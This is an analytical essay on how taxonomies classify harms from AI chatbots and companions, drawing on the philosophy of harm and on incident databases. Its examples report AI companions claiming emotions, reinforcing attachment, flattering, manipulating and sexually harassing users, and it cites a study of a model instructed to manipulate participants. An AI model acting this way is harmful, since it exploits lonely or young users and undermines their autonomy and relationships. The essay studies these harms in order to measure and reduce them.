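# Taxonomies of harm for AI chatbots: outcomes, mechanisms and developmental contexts

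## What is a taxonomy of chatbot harm, and why separate outcomes, mechanisms and contexts?

A taxonomy of chatbot harm sorts the ways using a chatbot can hurt a person. A chatbot here is a program that holds open-ended conversations and runs on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot. Replika and Character.AI offer AI companions, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, though some people use general-purpose chatbots in the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship, while 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used them for emotional support or advice.

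Clinicians have reported compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people, delusions and suicidal crises among chatbot users. Many lists of harm include these outcomes alongside things the chatbot did, such as manipulating or flattering the user, and facts about the user, such as being young or lonely.

### What the taxonomies are for

Researchers use taxonomies to count harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined real incidents to work out how common each kind of harm was, whom it affected and what led to it. Any such count depends on the categories, because two cases can be counted together only if someone has decided that they are of the same kind.

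Testers need categories too, because a safety test has to target a particular harm. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected the existing safety tests for generative AI and compared them with a taxonomy of harm to find gaps in what the tests covered.

A taxonomy can also help settle who is responsible. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) examines 10,371 user posts and conversations involving harmful behaviour by Replika. It separates behaviour the AI started, such as verbal abuse or sexual harassment, from behaviour the user started, such as asking for advice on self-harm. A company would presumably find it harder to excuse harassment that its own product started.

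Lawmakers have a similar need. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* recommends legislation that mitigates extreme harms for all users and that targets design features rather than content. To write such legislation, lawmakers need a list of things that happen to people, to specify the harms, and a list of things that products do, to specify the design features.

### Outcome, mechanism, context and risk

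An outcome is what happens to the person, such as lost sleep, withdrawal from friends, an injury or death. A mechanism is something the chatbot or product does that contributes to the outcome, such as praising a user's bad decision or sending notifications at midnight. Context is the set of user circumstances that make an outcome more or less likely or severe. It includes health, isolation and the reason for using the chatbot. It also includes developmental context, which covers a child's or adolescent's age, maturity and dependence on adults.

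*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often use "risk" as another word for harm. NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining the two, so a common but mild harm and a rare but grave one may both deserve attention, and someone still has to judge which deserves more. NIST also counts harm to groups, organisations, society and the environment, so harm to a chatbot's user is only a small part of what its definition covers. NIST is now revising the framework.

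The NIST definition refers to the "circumstance or event" that would lead to harm, without separating the two. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, divided that phrase into the AI's behaviour and the user's context when they built a taxonomy from a survey of people with experience of mental health problems. With their division, all three terms fit into the definition:

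risk = f( P(outcome | mechanism, context), severity of the outcome )

Risk depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, given what the chatbot does and who is using it. The same message may carry almost no risk for one user and a good deal for another. A high risk does not prove that anyone has been harmed.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A 15-year-old boy has just changed schools. Every night for months he talks to an AI companion, which sends him messages about how lonely it is without him. He stops seeing his friends and sleeps badly. In three columns, the case looks like this:

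| Outcome | Mechanism | Context |
|---|---|---|
| He stops seeing his friends; he sleeps badly | The companion's messages claim feelings for it, and present his company as the cure for its loneliness | He is 15 (developmental context); he has just changed schools; he talks to the companion every night |

The entries under "mechanism" match two categories from a Microsoft study, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which defines eight behaviours of AI models that may lead to psychological harm. The two are "claiming emotions" and "attachment reinforcement". In attachment reinforcement, the model presents the user's continued engagement as meeting its own emotional needs, for instance by asking the user to stay or come back for that reason.

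The nightly talking is harder to classify. The table lists it as a circumstance that makes lost sleep and lost friendships more likely. It is not a mechanism, because it is something the boy does, and it is not an injury on its own. A clinician who thought the boy could no longer stop might well classify it as an outcome.

The columns also do not establish a cause. Changing schools can make a boy lose touch with his friends and sleep badly, and the table would look the same if that were the cause here.

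Suppose a coder, the person who assigns cases to categories, may choose only one label and picks "emotional manipulation". This label describes only the companion's messages, so the boy is in the same category as a 40-year-old who received an identical message, found it silly and went to bed. Someone reading the totals cannot tell how many people in the category lost sleep or friends, how many were unharmed, or how many were children.

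If the coder picks "social isolation" instead, the record includes the lost friendships but not the messages or the bad sleep. The boy might then be counted with a widower who stopped going out because he preferred a chatbot that had never claimed to miss him. A company that wanted to reduce the number of social isolation cases would not know whether to change what its companion writes. A school that could have helped a new pupil settle in would find no mention of the move. And if two coders chose different labels, any test of the taxonomy's reliability would count this as a disagreement, though both had read the case correctly.

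One remedy is to allow several labels per case. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) has nine types of harm, and a single incident can fall under several of them. This is an improvement because the coder no longer has to leave anything out. But if a flat list contained both "emotional manipulation" and "social isolation", ticking both would make one boy's story look like two harms and would not record that one may have led to the other.

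Experimental evidence also supports measuring mechanisms and outcomes separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes "process harm", the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning at all, from "outcome harm", the damage that may follow if the attempt works. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while a control group read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in one version of the chat, and in another gave it a hidden goal but no such instruction. Afterwards they measured changes in participants' beliefs and willingness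 to act on them, including with money.

How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The experiment tested conversations about policy, money and health, not months of companionship as in the invented case. For ethical reasons, the researchers measured changes of mind rather than real damage. Even so, it would be rash to treat a count of manipulative messages as a count of people harmed by them. Nguyen and colleagues separate how users rely on a companion from what happens to them, so they can test whether the two are related.

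The columns also require different evidence. Akpinar and colleagues measure only what the AI writes because, they argue, psychological harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations, and a company's logs do not contain enough information to establish it. For example, a single affectionate reply may be harmless even if a long run of them is not. A company could use this method to track mechanisms across a very large number of conversations without learning about outcomes such as poor sleep. To study those, researchers have to question users or follow them over time.

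### How the earlier taxonomies sorted harm

One influential scheme is older than ChatGPT. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms
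- automation, access and environmental harms

These six areas are based on different principles. Misinformation depends on the quality of the text and malicious use on the user's intent, while the fifth area exists because some products hold conversations.

Weidinger and colleagues already separated mechanisms from types of harm, with a line for each in every area. For human-computer interaction, the mechanism is that the application engages the user through conversation. The types of harm include unsafe use by people who trust the model too much, violations of privacy, and stereotypes built into products, such as "assistants" that are female by default. That line also includes "psychological vulnerabilities", but none of the area's three specific risks is about distress, isolation or lost sleep, so the invented boy has no obvious place there. The gap is understandable, since the team finished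 its work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and left out risks that depended on specific applications.

The 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues added context by proposing three layers of testing: the capability of the system, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems such as institutions. In their misinformation example, a capability test can show that a model is likely to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the model and whether the application labels its output clearly. The effect on public knowledge depends in turn on factors such as fact-checking institutions. The layers classify tests rather than harms, but they are based on the idea that the same output can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another.

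Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, cast a wider net. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic systems of all sorts, and presented the result at a conference in 2023. "Sociotechnical" means that the harm comes from technology and social conditions together. Their five types are:

- representational harms, in which systems reinforce demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about social groups
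- allocative harms, in which people lose opportunities or money, for example in housing or employment
- quality-of-service harms, in which a product works worse for some groups than for others
- interpersonal harms, in which technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and agency
- social system harms, which affect whole societies, such as misinformation and environmental damage

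The types differ in what the system damages, from one person's standing or opportunities to society at large. A chatbot user's distress would fall under interpersonal harms, in the sub-type "diminished health and well-being". Shelby and colleagues list emotional manipulation, exploitation of users' behaviour, wrong inferences about health, and safety failures such as collisions among its sources, and physical harm, distress, loss of dignity and damage to reputation among its results. The sub-type therefore covers both the boy who sleeps badly and someone injured in a collision involving an algorithm.

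This was a reasonable choice for Shelby and colleagues, who were writing for practitioners who knew little about harms and needed a manageable list of what could go wrong with almost any algorithmic system. They also warned that a taxonomy can draw attention to some problems and away from others. A researcher who wants to know why some users of AI companions come to harm needs finer categories.

Chandra and colleagues discuss both the 2021 areas and Shelby's five types. They object that taxonomies often treat psychological risk as a sub-category of a broader scheme, without enough detail. They add that past studies overlooked user circumstances that affect how severe the harm is and when it appears.

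*The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, a study of Replika, started with a codebook (a set of written definitions for assigning cases to categories) adapted from existing taxonomies. Its categories included emotional harm, loss of agency and financial loss. In discussion, the research team found that this focus on adverse outcomes overlooked manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. They rebuilt the scheme around what the AI did and ended with 13 categories of harmful behaviour. The new scheme captured the missing conduct, but it classified mechanisms instead of outcomes, so it did not record what happened to the users.

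### The Stanford workshop

Experts at a Stanford University workshop had run into a similar difficulty with social media. A 2025 report from the workshop sorted 22 potential online harms into four categories, including threats to safety and harms to health and wellbeing. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Jeff Hancock Offers Key Takeaways*, participants noticed that some of the "harms" were better understood as explanations. One was social comparison, the habit of measuring oneself against other people, which might explain an outcome but shouldn't itself be measured as one. Participants also discussed which harms were specific to young people, giving content about body image as an example.

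The Stanford Center for Digital Health, a co-host of that workshop, has since held one on chatbots with the university's Tech Impact Policy Center. Researchers, industry representatives, policymakers and public health experts attended. According to the center's *AI Safety*, the workshop addressed how to define and categorise the potential harms of chatbots, how to measure them in real-world settings, and how measurement could better support mitigation and safety improvements. The recommendations included clearer taxonomies, more standardised measurement, and more coordination between industry, academia and regulators.

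Participants also stressed the need to distinguish harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them, and both from the social and developmental contexts that shape a user's experience. DeepMind's 2021 overview listed mechanisms and types of harm separately for each of its six areas, but had no entry for the user's age or circumstances.

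## When has a chatbot harmed its user, and compared with what?

Separating outcomes from mechanisms does not determine which outcomes are harms. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening for a year and is still lonely. The chatbot may have kept him from making friends, or he might have had an even worse year without it. Anyone who says the chatbot harmed him is comparing his year with the one he would have had without it.

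Philosophers call the situation used for comparison a baseline. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most popular theory of harm at present. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a standard version: an event is overall harmful to a person if and only if that person would have been better off had it not happened. The comparison is with the "closest possible world", a situation as similar as possible to the real one except that the event does not occur. In symbols:

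H = W(baseline) − W(actual)

W is the person's well-being. The event harmed the person overall if H is positive and benefited them overall if H is negative. A life-saving operation hurts, so it is harmful in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, but it is beneficial overall because the patient would otherwise have died.

Comparing the man's life now with his life before he started using the chatbot can give the wrong answer. Immerman explains why with the case of a patient whose disease is getting worse. A treatment slows the decline, so the patient is worse off than before the treatment but better off than without it. The same could be true of the lonely man. Suppose his well-being was 60 before he started and is 55 a year later, but would have fallen to 50 without the chatbot because his closest friends moved away. If he answered the same survey questions at both times,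 his score would drop by 5 points, even though the chatbot had left him 5 points better off.

Some philosophers still defend a historical baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* defends one as part of a causal account, on which an event harms someone only if it causes them to be worse off than before. On that account, the friends' departure would not count as harm done by the chatbot. Immerman objects that if you push someone out of the way of a car and they skin a knee, you have caused them to be worse off than they were a moment earlier, but you surely haven't harmed them overall.

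### Two baselines for AI companions

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, apply the counterfactual account with two baselines: a world without the AI companion, and a world in which the companion is "more responsibly designed". They count a person as harmed if the person is worse off overall than they would be in either world, and say that one viable comparison is enough to establish harm.

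In an invented continuation of the lonely man's case, his well-being is 55 with the chatbot he has, 50 without it, and 70 with a better design:

| Baseline | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 50 − 55 = −5 | The chatbot benefits him by 5 |
| Better design | 70 − 55 = 15 | The chatbot harms him by 15 |

Under Knox and colleagues' definition, the chatbot has harmed its user. The company could truthfully advertise that its customers are better off with the product than without it, even while a critic truthfully says that it is harming them.

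The baselines also require different experiments. Researchers can estimate the 5 points with a trial that gives the chatbot to some people and withholds it from others. To estimate the 15, they would have to randomly assign people to two versions of the product, because nobody in the first trial used the better design.

Knox and colleagues also say that a failure to benefit someone is not a harm, because the same failure "might also feature in the relevant counterfactual". This works when the benefit is missing from both worlds. If neither chatbot would have taught the man to cook, his inability to cook lowers his well-being equally in both worlds and doesn't change H. In the example, though, he has the extra well-being in the baseline but not in his actual life. The company could fairly ask why those 15 points are a harm and not a benefit it failed to provide.

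The answer depends on what would have to change for the man to gain the extra points. Suppose the chatbot gives sulky replies whenever he mentions his friends, and an otherwise identical version without those replies would have left him at 62. The other 8 points would come from a feature for rehearsing difficult conversations. The sulky replies leave him 7 points worse off, and it seems right to call this harm even though he is still better off than with no chatbot. He misses out on the other 8 points only in the sense that members of a gym without a swimming pool miss out on swimming.

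The definition is consistent with the statement about benefits if "more responsibly designed" means the same companion without its harmful traits, but not if it means the best companion the company could have built. On the second reading, almost every product harms its users, because someone can nearly always think of an improvement. Knox and colleagues limit the comparison to "realistic alternatives", which helps but doesn't exclude a companion with an added rehearsal feature.

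Not all of their examples are easy to classify. A jealous companion that discourages its user from seeing other people clearly has a harmful trait. But they also list the absence of natural endings, since some users feel too guilty to delete a companion that will otherwise go on indefinitely. This could be described as a missing benefit, because a designer has to add a healthy ending, or equally as a burden that the product creates and the designer could remove. I doubt we can tell from the wording alone which description is right.

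### Worse alternatives and missing help

Critics of the counterfactual account often raise cases of preemption, in which a bad event prevents a worse one. In an example that Hanna and Immerman both discuss, Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight has been to anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Phil is therefore better off than he would have been if Knight had not choked him, so on that account the choking benefits him.

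A company could use the same reasoning as a defence. Suppose its manipulative companion leaves a user at 40, but without it he would have downloaded a rival's product and ended up at 30. Compared with that baseline, the company has left him 10 points better off.

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, and Hanna reply to some cases of this kind by separating overall harm from *pro tanto* harm. The companion may have harmed the user in one respect, by making him lose sleep, even if he is better off overall. This distinction is useful for a taxonomy because a coder can record the lost sleep without first working out what the rival's product would have done.

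In Knight's case, Hanna goes further and changes the baseline for free actions. Hanna argues that we should compare the choking with a world in which Knight does not perform an act of that type, where the type depends on the most basic intention behind the act, which is to hurt Phil. Immerman instead asks how Phil would have fared if Knight had done nothing to him. Both conclude that Knight harmed Phil. Neither solution changes the verdict on the company, because the worse alternative is a rival's product, and the user would still have gone to the rival if the company had done nothing.

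The better-design baseline seems to handle this case better, since the user would presumably have been above 40 with a responsible companion. *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (Feinberg, 1986) suggests a similar revision for legal cases, which compares what happened with how things would have gone "had A acted as he should have". But the better-design baseline assumes that the user would have stayed with the responsible companion. If he had found it dull and left for the rival within a week, better design would not have helped him.

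Feinberg discusses a court case from 1932 with a similar difficulty. A boy was falling to certain death when he touched a wire that an electric company had negligently left live, and the current killed him. Feinberg holds that the company harmed the boy, but much less seriously than usual, because the current shortened his life by perhaps a second.

The other standard objection concerns omissions. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him, which the philosopher Ben Bradley finds implausible. Hanna replies that a missing benefit counts as a harm only if there is an event, such as Batman's change of mind, and Robin is better off in the closest possible world without it. If Batman would otherwise have handed over the clubs, Hanna accepts that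 he harmed Robin slightly.

This reply has the awkward result of treating two chatbot companies differently even though their users are equally badly served. Suppose one company builds a feature that connects users in crisis to a human counsellor, then removes it a week before launch to save money. In the closest world where the company doesn't remove the feature, users get it, so the removal harms those it would have helped. A second company never thinks of the feature. It made no decision that we can imagine reversed, so the reply gives no grounds for saying that it harmed its users. The better-design baseline treats the two companies alike.

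On the account Immerman prefers, only doing something to a person can harm them, and failing to help can be a grave wrong without being a harm. He gives the example of an adult at the beach who ignores a niece while she drowns, which is terrible but not as bad as drowning her. Someone classifying chatbot incidents on this account would put overlooking a suicidal message in a different category from encouraging suicide. I think the categories should be separate anyway, since the remedies differ, but a count of "harms" that left out missed crises would mislead most readers.

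### Who chooses the baseline?

If the verdict on harm changes with the baseline, it matters who picks the baseline. Hanna reports the philosopher Alastair Norcross's view that the context of a conversation makes one alternative salient, and that harm therefore cannot play a fundamental role in ethical theory. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross and argues that moral theorists can still use it to say that some acts simply are harmful. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the comparison but restricts it to alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises.

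Using responsibility to choose the baseline brings moral judgement into the definition of harm. Immerman considers a baseline on which the agent does the "moral minimum", meeting their obligations and no more. He objects that people are sometimes obliged to do harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler is doing the right thing but still injures the dog. Similarly, a company might be right to cut off a 15-year-old who has become attached to an adult companion product. If he is miserable afterwards, the decision doesn't count as harm on this baseline, because a responsible company would have cut him off too.

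The definition of harm can also be circular, if a responsible design is one that avoids harming users and harm means being worse off than under a responsible design. To avoid this, someone has to define a responsible design without referring to harm, for example as a companion that does not discourage its user from leaving a conversation. Immerman's "do nothing" baseline also avoids this circularity, though *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023) argues that it has implausible implications in cases similar to those it was meant to solve.

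### Interests and bad states

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg treats harm as the invasion of an interest. A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. He distinguishes "welfare interests" in things people need whatever their goals, such as health and enough money, from "ulterior interests" in long-term goals, such as raising a family or writing a book.

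A passing wish does not create an interest, so a user who is annoyed that a chatbot refused to write a rude poem has not been harmed. But if a user wants a family and stops dating because a companion chatbot keeps objecting, the harm is probably serious. This distinction helps to decide what belongs in W, but we still need a baseline to judge whether an interest has been set back. Feinberg's 1986 paper makes the counterfactual comparison part of his analysis.

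Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, departs further from the formula. She holds that causing someone pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them, because these states are bad in themselves, whether or not the person would otherwise have been in a worse one. Harman wants to explain cases in which a woman conceives a child who will be blind, when she could have waited three months and had a different child who could see. The blind child is not worse off than he would otherwise have been, since he would not have existed, but Harman thinks the mother's decision harms him.

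Harman accepts that, on her account, a surgeon who saves your life also harms you. The surgeon acts permissibly because the operation prevents a greater harm, and calling it a harm explains why surgery is a last resort. She adds that a larger benefit does not by itself justify a harm. If the lonely man's chatbot causes him anguish with its sulking, his enjoyment of the conversations is not enough to excuse the company. The company would have a better excuse if the conversations were preventing something worse, such as a severe depression.

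Harman must still establish whether the chatbot caused the anguish. She assumes that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, so she still has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that the counterfactual and causal accounts are probably both false, given the counterexamples to each.

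Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the two ideas and holds that a person suffers a harm if they are either worse off or badly off. This definition describes the person's condition and does not specify its cause.

### A poor confidant and a missing therapist

The accounts lead to different conclusions in two hypothetical cases. A woman used to confide in a friend who belittled her and repeated her secrets. She now confides in a chatbot and is happier, although it flatters her and has encouraged her to quarrel with her colleagues. A man with depression cannot afford a therapist and has no other source of help. He talks to a chatbot and feels slightly better, but he is still depressed.

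| Account | The chatbot replaces a poor confidant | The chatbot stands in for a missing therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, no chatbot | Benefit, if she would have kept the friend | Benefit, since he would have had no help |
| Knox and colleagues, better design | Harm, if a chatbot that flattered less would have left her better off | Harm only if a more responsible chatbot would have left him better off |
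| Feinberg, interests | Harm to her interest in her career, if the quarrels set it back | No harm, unless the chatbot sets back his recovery |
| Harman, bad states | Harm if the chatbot causes her distress, even if she is happier overall | No harm from the depression, which the chatbot did not cause |
| Unruh, hybrid | She suffers a harm if she is badly off, or worse off than in the chosen baseline | He suffers a harm because he is badly off, whatever the cause |

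No therapist was available to the man, so without the chatbot he would have had nobody. If the chatbot helped him less than a good therapist would have, that difference is therefore not a harm. Similarly, Knox and colleagues list as a potential benefit that companions can offer support people might otherwise go without where stigma is strong or care is scarce.

But the alternative can change while he is using the chatbot. Suppose a clinic offers him a place and he turns it down because the chatbot seems good enough. Without the chatbot he would now be seeing a therapist, so a product that benefited him in March could be harming him in September. Similarly, the woman's alternative is at first her unpleasant friend, but if she would have tired of that friend within a year and found a kinder one, the chatbot may be keeping her from a good friendship. A study that lasts a few weeks could easily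 find only the early benefit.

### Does harm have to be felt?

Everything so far leaves open what W measures. Knox and colleagues give a working list of harms that they treat as fundamental, meaning roughly that they are bad in their own right:

- reduced emotional well-being: more suffering or less happiness
- reduced autonomy: less capacity to set and pursue one's own ends
- reduced connection with the physical world outside digital devices
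- diminished quality of human relationships
- deception: coming to believe something false because another party willfully misrepresents it
- reduced social belonging
- death
- injustice
- unequal distribution of well-being

Knox and colleagues add two instrumental harms, which matter because of what they lead to. One is reduced resources, such as time, money and attention. The other is reduced human social influence, meaning more of the influence on people comes from AI and less from other humans. They do not present the list as a definitive taxonomy, and they treat the links from companions' traits to these effects as hypotheses for others to test.

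Only the loss of emotional well-being is felt by definition. Feinberg argues that people can be harmed without feeling it. In his example, an unseen attacker shoots a man in the back of the head, and the man dies without feeling anything or knowing he was in danger. The killer has still violated his interest in staying alive. Feinberg admits that death is a hard case for his theory, because afterwards no person is left to be in a harmed condition. He answers that the harm is to the man's interests, most of which his death permanently defeats.

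Deception is a more ordinary test case. Imagine a widow who believes that a company employee writes her chatbot companion's messages and has grown fond of her. The company encourages this belief, the messages make her happy, and she never learns the truth. If W measures only how she feels, the company has benefited her. If she has a settled desire for a real friend, Feinberg's account implies that the company has set back an important interest of hers while letting her think it was fulfilled. If learning the truth would not have bothered her or stopped her from chatting, it is much less clear that she has lost anything.

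The definition of deception also combines a mechanism, the company's false claim, with an outcome, the widow's false belief. Akbulut and colleagues' "process harm" would cover the claim even if she had not believed it. A codebook can record the claim and the belief separately. It would also need a rule for companions that write "I missed you" when no one at the company decided to deceive the user, because it is debatable whether a language model misrepresents anything willfully.

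Autonomy is harder to judge. Suppose a student is content to let a chatbot choose her courses, her clothes and her replies to friends. Delegating decisions does not always reduce autonomy; people can hire an accountant without losing any. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, the student's autonomy is reduced if she becomes less able to decide what she wants and act on it. They point out that a product can give people what they want now while working against what they want on reflection, as when someone hands a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit.

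Feinberg holds that any interference with a voluntary action harms a person's interest in liberty, if only slightly. The student's chatbot does not interfere, since it does what she asks. To show that it harms her on his account, one would need to show that she has an interest in running her own life. Similarly, Feinberg holds that making someone a worse person harms them only if they have an interest in being good. He would deny that a chatbot harms a contented user merely by flattering him into vanity. People who think that good character is part of a good life will disagree, and the formula for H is compatible with both views. A related dispute is whether dependence on a chatbot is a harm in itself.

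A mood questionnaire would therefore detect no harm to either the widow or the student. To find any, researchers would have to ask what the widow believes and what the student can still do on her own. Researchers could also count the same loss twice. If friendships matter only because they make people happy, a scheme that subtracts points for a lost friendship and again for the resulting sadness exaggerates the harm.

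### Starting from ethical theories

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, try to make a list of harms less arbitrary by connecting it to moral philosophy. Their scheme, HARM66+, sorts more than 66 types of harm into 11 categories. Five cover harm to things like ecosystems, infrastructure and institutions, and six cover harm to individuals. They define harm as "any adverse effect or damage", whether or not anyone intended it. This definition includes no baseline, so we cannot use it to determine whether the lonely man at 55 has suffered an adverse effect.

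Khan and Prithula drew up their categories from harms already listed in the literature, rather than deriving them strictly from ethical theories. They then checked the categories against eleven theories, including utilitarianism, rights-based ethics and the ethics of care. Under each theory, they rated each category as directly, indirectly or conditionally unethical, or as neutral. They rated psychological and cognitive harm as directly unethical under seven theories, and physical or medical harm under ten.

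Khan and Prithula report a "strong" consensus on nine categories and a "moderate" one on the other two, supported by significance tests. The published figures correspond to scoring "direct" as 3, "indirect" as 2 and "conditional" as 1, then testing whether the average differs from zero. The tests add very little, because Khan and Prithula never gave a "neutral" rating and so every category was bound to pass. Although the ratings don't show that the list is complete or that its categories are divided in the right places, they show that people with different moral theories could all have some reason to care about each category. That is useful to know if regulators in different countries are to share a list.

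Khan and Prithula tested each category by asking whether, without it, the others would fail to cover some morally important harm. Every category passed, but the types of harm within them are less clearly separated. The psychological category contains "mental health harm", which is an outcome, and "cognitive manipulation and behavioral control", which could describe a mechanism. A separate technological category includes "cognitive and psychological tech harm". A third category groups loss of individual control, agency and choice with political and legal harms. A coder could reasonably put the student who lets a chatbot run her life in any of the three.

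## Which harmful outcomes do the taxonomies list, and how do they sort them?

Khan and Prithula checked their categories against ethical theories, but many lists of harm just collect reports of things that went wrong. Markham, Remfry and colleagues, in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, reviewed sources from 2024 and 2025. They included news and technology journalism as well as academic work because the technology was new and changing quickly. They found 11 groups of harm to individual users, which they treat separately from harm to society, rights or the environment.

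### Eleven groups of harm to users

The names of the 11 groups mix outcomes with mechanisms. Some describe exposure to content that may or may not hurt the user.

| Group | What the name describes |
|---|---|
| Impact on critical thinking | Outcome |
| Impact on real relationships | Outcome |
| Physical or psychological harm | Outcome |
| Overdependency and addiction | Outcome, though researchers dispute whether dependence is a harm in itself |
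| Language standardisation | Outcome if the user's own language changes, otherwise mechanism |
| Data exploitation and loss of privacy | Mechanism (exploitation) and outcome (loss) |
| Financial exploitation | Mechanism; the outcome is lost money |
| Emotional manipulation | Mechanism |
| Propagation of demographic bias | Mechanism |
| False information and misinformation | Exposure |
| Exposure to sexual content | Exposure |

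An adult who asks a companion chatbot for an erotic story and a 12-year-old who comes across one by accident both encounter sexual content, but only the child is likely to be worse off. Similarly, a wrong answer about a film's release date is false information even if the user never acts on it.

Language standardisation is harder to classify because the term can refer to a chatbot's behaviour or to its effect on users. A chatbot may answer everyone in the same bland English, and a user who grew up with a regional dialect may begin to write the same way. On Feinberg's account, this change in the user would be a harm only if the user had an interest in keeping the dialect.

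The group "physical or psychological harm" covers everything from a week of anxiety to a suicide, whereas Chandra and colleagues distinguish 21 psychological impacts. The group also overlaps with others. If a manipulative companion chatbot persuades a woman to drop her friends and she becomes depressed, her case belongs in three of the 11 groups.

The first version of the review by Markham and colleagues had 13 groups. The second version no longer lists "harmful ideation and dangerous advice" or "impact on work opportunities" separately. An injury from following dangerous advice still fits under physical harm, but the loss of a job has no obvious place.

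Most of the groups correspond to an area of the user's life, such as money, relationships or thinking. This helps parents and teachers know what to look out for, but it makes harms harder to count, since the same event can affect several areas.

### Harms that other people can verify

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework designed to help researchers compare and combine counts of harm from different databases. It comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's annotators had spent a year working through about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports mainly from English-language news.

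In Hoffmann and Frase's framework, an AI harm has four elements: an entity that experiences harm or potential harm, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would not have occurred without the system, or would not have occurred had the system behaved differently. These two tests resemble Knox and colleagues' two baselines, though Hoffmann and Frase do not require the different behaviour to be more responsible.

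They then sort harms by whether a third party can observe them. Tangible harms include injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The suggested intangible harms are detrimental content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. Organisations can add others.

This division exists because people agree more about tangible harm. CSET's annotators were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club used an AI camera that kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

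Psychological harm is intangible under this definition. Hoffmann and Frase recognised it but left it out of the version they applied to the AI Incident Database, choosing instead intangible harms that were relatively frequent, of interest to policymakers and easier to assess. This makes the data more consistent, but the data omit a chatbot user's distress unless it leads to something tangible, such as an injury or a medical bill.

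"Detrimental content" also fits oddly in a list of harms, because a coder can record hateful text without knowing whether it hurt anyone. CSET's later report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, examines how harms come about.

### The MIT scale

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker applies a version of CSET's categories to the AI Incident Database. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, each with five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Ten are based on CSET's framework. The initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (broadly, damage to people's knowledge or reasoning), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

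The additions seem to be recent, because an export of the tracker from 10 June 2026 still had ten categories. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed that export and proposed a statistical method to help decide which harms deserve attention first. It highlighted environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms. Psychological harm could not appear in the results because the data had no column for it.

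The new categories also differ in how they are defined. Psychological harm is defined by the damage, while child sexual exploitation and abuse is defined by the victim and the act. A case in which a chatbot draws a child into a sexual conversation could therefore be rated in both, which is why the initiative warns that counts overlap across categories.

The tracker's other severity ratings do not specify whether the chatbot's user or someone else was hurt, although its records name alleged victims. *AI Harmonics* (2025) contrasts the tracker with AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents whose annotators record which group of people suffered each type of harm.

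MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, used a ten-category version of the scale in a survey of experts and published the definition of every level. Two of the columns are:

- **Physical harm:** up to minor injuries (level 1); moderate to severe injuries without loss of life (2); 1 to 99 deaths (3); up to a million deaths (4); more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence (5)
- **Financial loss:** under $10,000 (level 1); up to $1 million (2); up to $100 million (3); up to $10 billion (4); $100 billion or more (5)

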